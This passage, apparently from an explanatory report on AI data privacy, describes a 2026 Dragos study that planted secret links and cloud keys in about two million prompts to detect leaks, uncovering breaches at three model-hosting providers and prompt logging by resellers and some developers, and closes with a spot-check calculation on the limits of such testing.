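Many customers also rely on a provider's promise to delete what they send, but such promises have exceptions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days to meet legal obligations. Until recently, there was also little independent evidence about whether providers kept their promises.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested whether prompts sent to AI services leak. Between July and November 2026, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked.

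Dragos planted secrets in AI prompts and found that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tried some of the planted keys within hours. In the other two, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Even if a provider intends to delete every prompt, an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive.

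Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, individuals reselling access to models could log and keep customers' prompts. The systems of one Chinese AI developer, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. Separately, the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and opened some of them, even where the customer had asked for zero retention. It has since turned this off where it has found it, and says it found no sign that anything else had leaked.

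OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them after the research. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each one provider's connection to a particular model), some as a precaution. The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting the test to run continuously.

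Planted secrets can prove that a prompt leaked, but not that a provider deleted it. The spot-check formula applies here, with f as the fraction of prompts that the provider copies and whose planted secret someone then uses. If the provider copies one prompt in 10,000 and someone uses one in ten of the copied secrets, there is about a 37% chance that 100,000 test prompts would fail to reveal the copying. If the provider stores the prompts and nobody uses the secrets, f is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the copying. Better evidence would come from an attested service whose code cannot store prompts or send them elsewhere, though the customer would then have to trust the hardware.
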